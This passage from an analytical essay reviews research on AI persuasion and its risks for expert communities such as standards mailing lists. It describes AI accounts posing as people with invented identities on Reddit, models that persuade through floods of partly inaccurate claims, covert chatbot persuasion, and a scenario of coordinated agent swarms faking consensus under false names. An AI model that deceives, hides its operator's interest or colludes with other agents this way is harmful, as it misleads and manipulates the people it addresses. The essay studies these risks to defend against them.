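The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. That may be true of this design, but it doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's debates, without experimenting on anyone. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said that people who take part in a study provide a service and must be told of the risks, even low ones.

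The experiment also harmed the forum. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job without that trust. The damage would have been the same if the bots had won no deltas. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the study unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but as the title suggests, they still want researchers to run experiments openly.

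The result's great strength as evidence about persuasion is that the people in it were unpaid and were discussing opinions they had chosen to post. But the comparison with human members favors the AI, because the human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The team also had to discard more than half of the 1,061 posts it commented on because they were later deleted. This would bias the result if people tended to delete posts after getting certain kinds of reply.

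The three conditions don't separate replies that used an invented identity from replies that only argued, so the overall rates can't show how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much from lies. A story from a supposed rape survivor, for example, can change a reader's mind about sexual violence because the reader takes it as testimony. The rates do suggest that profiling people achieved little, since the gap between the personalised and generic replies was well within the margin of error.

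### Persuasion by volume

Controlled experiments with consenting participants give a clearer idea of how AI persuades. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

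The models followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective was to give a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Personalising the message added less than half a point on average, which fits the weak effect of profiling on Reddit.

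The extra facts were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make about 22 claims per conversation, roughly 30% of them inaccurate.

A model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to give information, so the false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. This is mildly encouraging for communities that insist on accuracy, because an agent that checks its facts may lose little persuasiveness.

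*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of experiments, which compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The AI and the human persuaders held text conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. Some returned after coaching that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

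| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also raised more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21p, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7p.

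Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. A community that capped length to spare its readers would therefore also take away much of an agent's advantage in an argument.

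Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner wrote was inaccurate. Five to ten months later, however, the AI's persuasive effect on the people who answered a follow-up survey had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Covert and open persuasion

An AI system could also slip its view into conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that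 openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have changed the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, and such effects fade.

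The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users about basic income. It mentioned basic income only briefly, in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make the subject more likely to come up. Users still became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

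Velez and colleagues conclude that people may have less to fear from covert persuasion than many think. That conclusion is less reassuring for an expert forum. On a standards mailing list, the working group has already gathered to discuss the protocol, so an agent doesn't have to wait for somebody to mention congestion. It can argue at full length while hiding its operator's interest in the outcome.

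The open conversation also shows that people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still be persuaded. Participants rated the chatbot in it as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than one that chatted about autumn. Telling people that a message is AI-written seems to offer little protection, since the label barely changed the message's effect in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

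### Would experts be as easy to persuade?

All of these experiments tested persuasion on members of the public, mostly about politics. The debaters and canvassers were experts at persuading, but nobody tried to persuade them. A network engineer arguing about congestion knows far more about her subject than most voters know about basic income, and her reputation suffers if she accepts a bad argument.

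Knowing more about an issue may slightly reduce an AI's advantage over human persuaders. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But even the better-informed participants were not specialists, so we can't confidently assume the trend holds for engineers.

In the peer-review trials, which more closely resemble an expert community, AI advice seldom changed reviewers' verdicts, but the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study often followed wrong suggestions. None of those AI systems was trying to persuade anyone. An experiment could test whether an AI can persuade specialists of a false conclusion when they have time to check its claims and colleagues to consult. Expert communities would learn much more from that than from another survey of voters.

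Colleagues are probably the best protection against an AI's false claims. The participants in the persuasion experiments talked to the AI alone, so nobody else could point them out. On a mailing list, one engineer who spots an error can tell everyone. But at five minutes per claim, she would need about three hours to check the 37 claims that the AI in the experiments typically made in a conversation.

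### How agents could fake a consensus

A group of agents can exert pressure without a good argument, simply by seeming to agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article by 22 researchers in *Science*, warns of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that do this. The agents in a swarm, according to the article's definition as quoted by ScienceBlog, keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

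Suppose a company wants a working group to reject a rival's design. Months in advance, a dozen of its agents join the group's mailing list under different names and make small, useful contributions to earn the regulars' trust. When the design comes up, one agent objects to its cost and another to its security. A third defends it at first, then says the objections have changed its mind. The agents drop the objections that people don't take seriously. An undecided engineer sees what looks like a dozen people with different concerns gradually coming to agree.

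She could be misled for two reasons. People tend to adopt what they think their peers believe, and they reasonably treat agreement among independent observers as evidence. These observers are not independent, so their agreement adds little information, as with fifty copies of one model. There would be no recycled paragraphs or near-identical essays to warn her, like those Ben Roberts noticed in the AFRINIC dispute.

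Rough consensus gives some protection because the chair weighs objections instead of counting them. But the chair must also judge whether the group has really considered an objection, and agents could supply a convincing discussion that ends by dismissing it. Sites that rank answers by votes are more exposed. Small groups are also more exposed than large ones, since a dozen fake accounts would be a tiny share of Reddit's millions of users but could outnumber the regulars on a specialist mailing list.

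Schroeder and colleagues describe what swarms could do but have not measured how well they work. They acknowledge that Russia's campaign on Twitter during the 2016 American election had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content. They attribute the lack of effect partly to the cost of human labour and to crude messages, and they expect language models to remove both limits. The Zurich experiment supports part of their case, because its accounts argued on a busy forum for months and apparently passed as people.

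Proposed defences against AI swarms include software that continually looks for suspicious coordination, public audits, and an international observatory backed by the United Nations. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarises the aim as detecting statistically unlikely agreement and making fake engagement less rewarding. A volunteer-run mailing list can't build such systems, but its chair can ask new participants whom they work for, talk to them at live meetings, and give little weight to agreement from accounts nobody can vouch for. These checks would burden honest newcomers and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, so the chair should probably save them for disputes where the number of supporters matters.

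### Inform, advocate or mediate?

Communities that admit agents could tell them to inform without advocating. The simulation agent would then post its 100 results and let the group decide what to do. This suits questions where the agent has data but no stake in the outcome, and it keeps the decision with the people who will run the networks.

However, informing people can also persuade them. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving information was the most persuasive strategy. An agent that never recommends anything can still push readers towards a conclusion through which facts it gives and how many. The rule could also suppress a useful warning. If the agent believes the protocol will collapse, the group is better off being told so than having to guess it from a table.

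Another possible norm is to advocate openly and include the counter-arguments. The agent would say that it thinks the draft needs a fix, explain why, and give the best case against its own view, including the 40 runs in which the protocol survived. It would also name its operator and any interest the operator has in the result. This suits the IETF, where someone has to raise an objection before the group can answer it.

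Stating the other side's case might make an agent less persuasive. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot often acknowledged the benefits of basic income before arguing against it, while its arguments in favour tended to be one-sided. The one-sided arguments had the larger effect, but the chatbot also made them more often, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. An agent in a deliberative community should state the other side's case even if this makes it less persuasive, because its aim should be for the group to reach the right answer, which may not be the agent's.

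The main weakness of this norm is that the agent writes both sides, so it can choose a poor counter-argument and refute it. If the agent posts the complete results, opponents can build a better counter-argument, and a length limit leaves them time to do so.

Finally, a community could let an AI act only as a mediator that helps people agree and takes no position itself. The best-known test of this used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can justify decisions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

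Small groups of people in Britain wrote their views on divisive issues such as immigration and the minimum wage. An AI system drafted several statements that might express each group's common ground, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised it, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people chose the AI's statements over those of human mediators about 56% of the time in direct comparisons. They also rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The best statements included the minority's concerns while respecting the majority's position.

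The Habermas Machine used a language model that was already old in 2024, and the systems of late 2026 can follow much longer and more technical discussions. A bigger obstacle for expert communities is that the Habermas Machine looked for statements people could accept and did not check facts. Five citizens who disagree about the minimum wage may reasonably settle on a compromise. But if four engineers think a protocol is safe and the fifth has found a way to crash it, all five might accept a statement that "the protocol is promising but some concerns remain", and the fault would still be there. A mediator for a working group would have to list each technical objection separately and say whether anyone had answered it, even if that made agreement harder.

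Mediators can also influence the outcome, since whoever drafts the summary decides which concerns to put first and which to leave out. Members should be able to correct the summary, and the mediator's operator should have no stake in the decision.

The Cosmos Institute's more recent *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* offers a way to judge such influence. It starts from deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens answers a survey, discusses the issues with the help of balanced information, and answers again. The study combined four of these polls, with 2,460 participants, to see how opinions change after good discussion. It then had more than 4,000 Americans discuss the same topics with AI models, to compare the two kinds of change. By this standard, persuasion is harmless, or even useful, when it leads people to the views they would have reached through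 fair discussion.

The comparison assumes that opinions in deliberative polls change mostly because of new information and careful thought rather than pressure to fit in. Expert communities could sometimes use a firmer standard. For example, a working group could record its members' views before an agent posts, after it posts, and again after someone reruns the simulation. If the agent had moved members towards a view that the rerun contradicted, the group would have good reason to limit what the agent could post next time.
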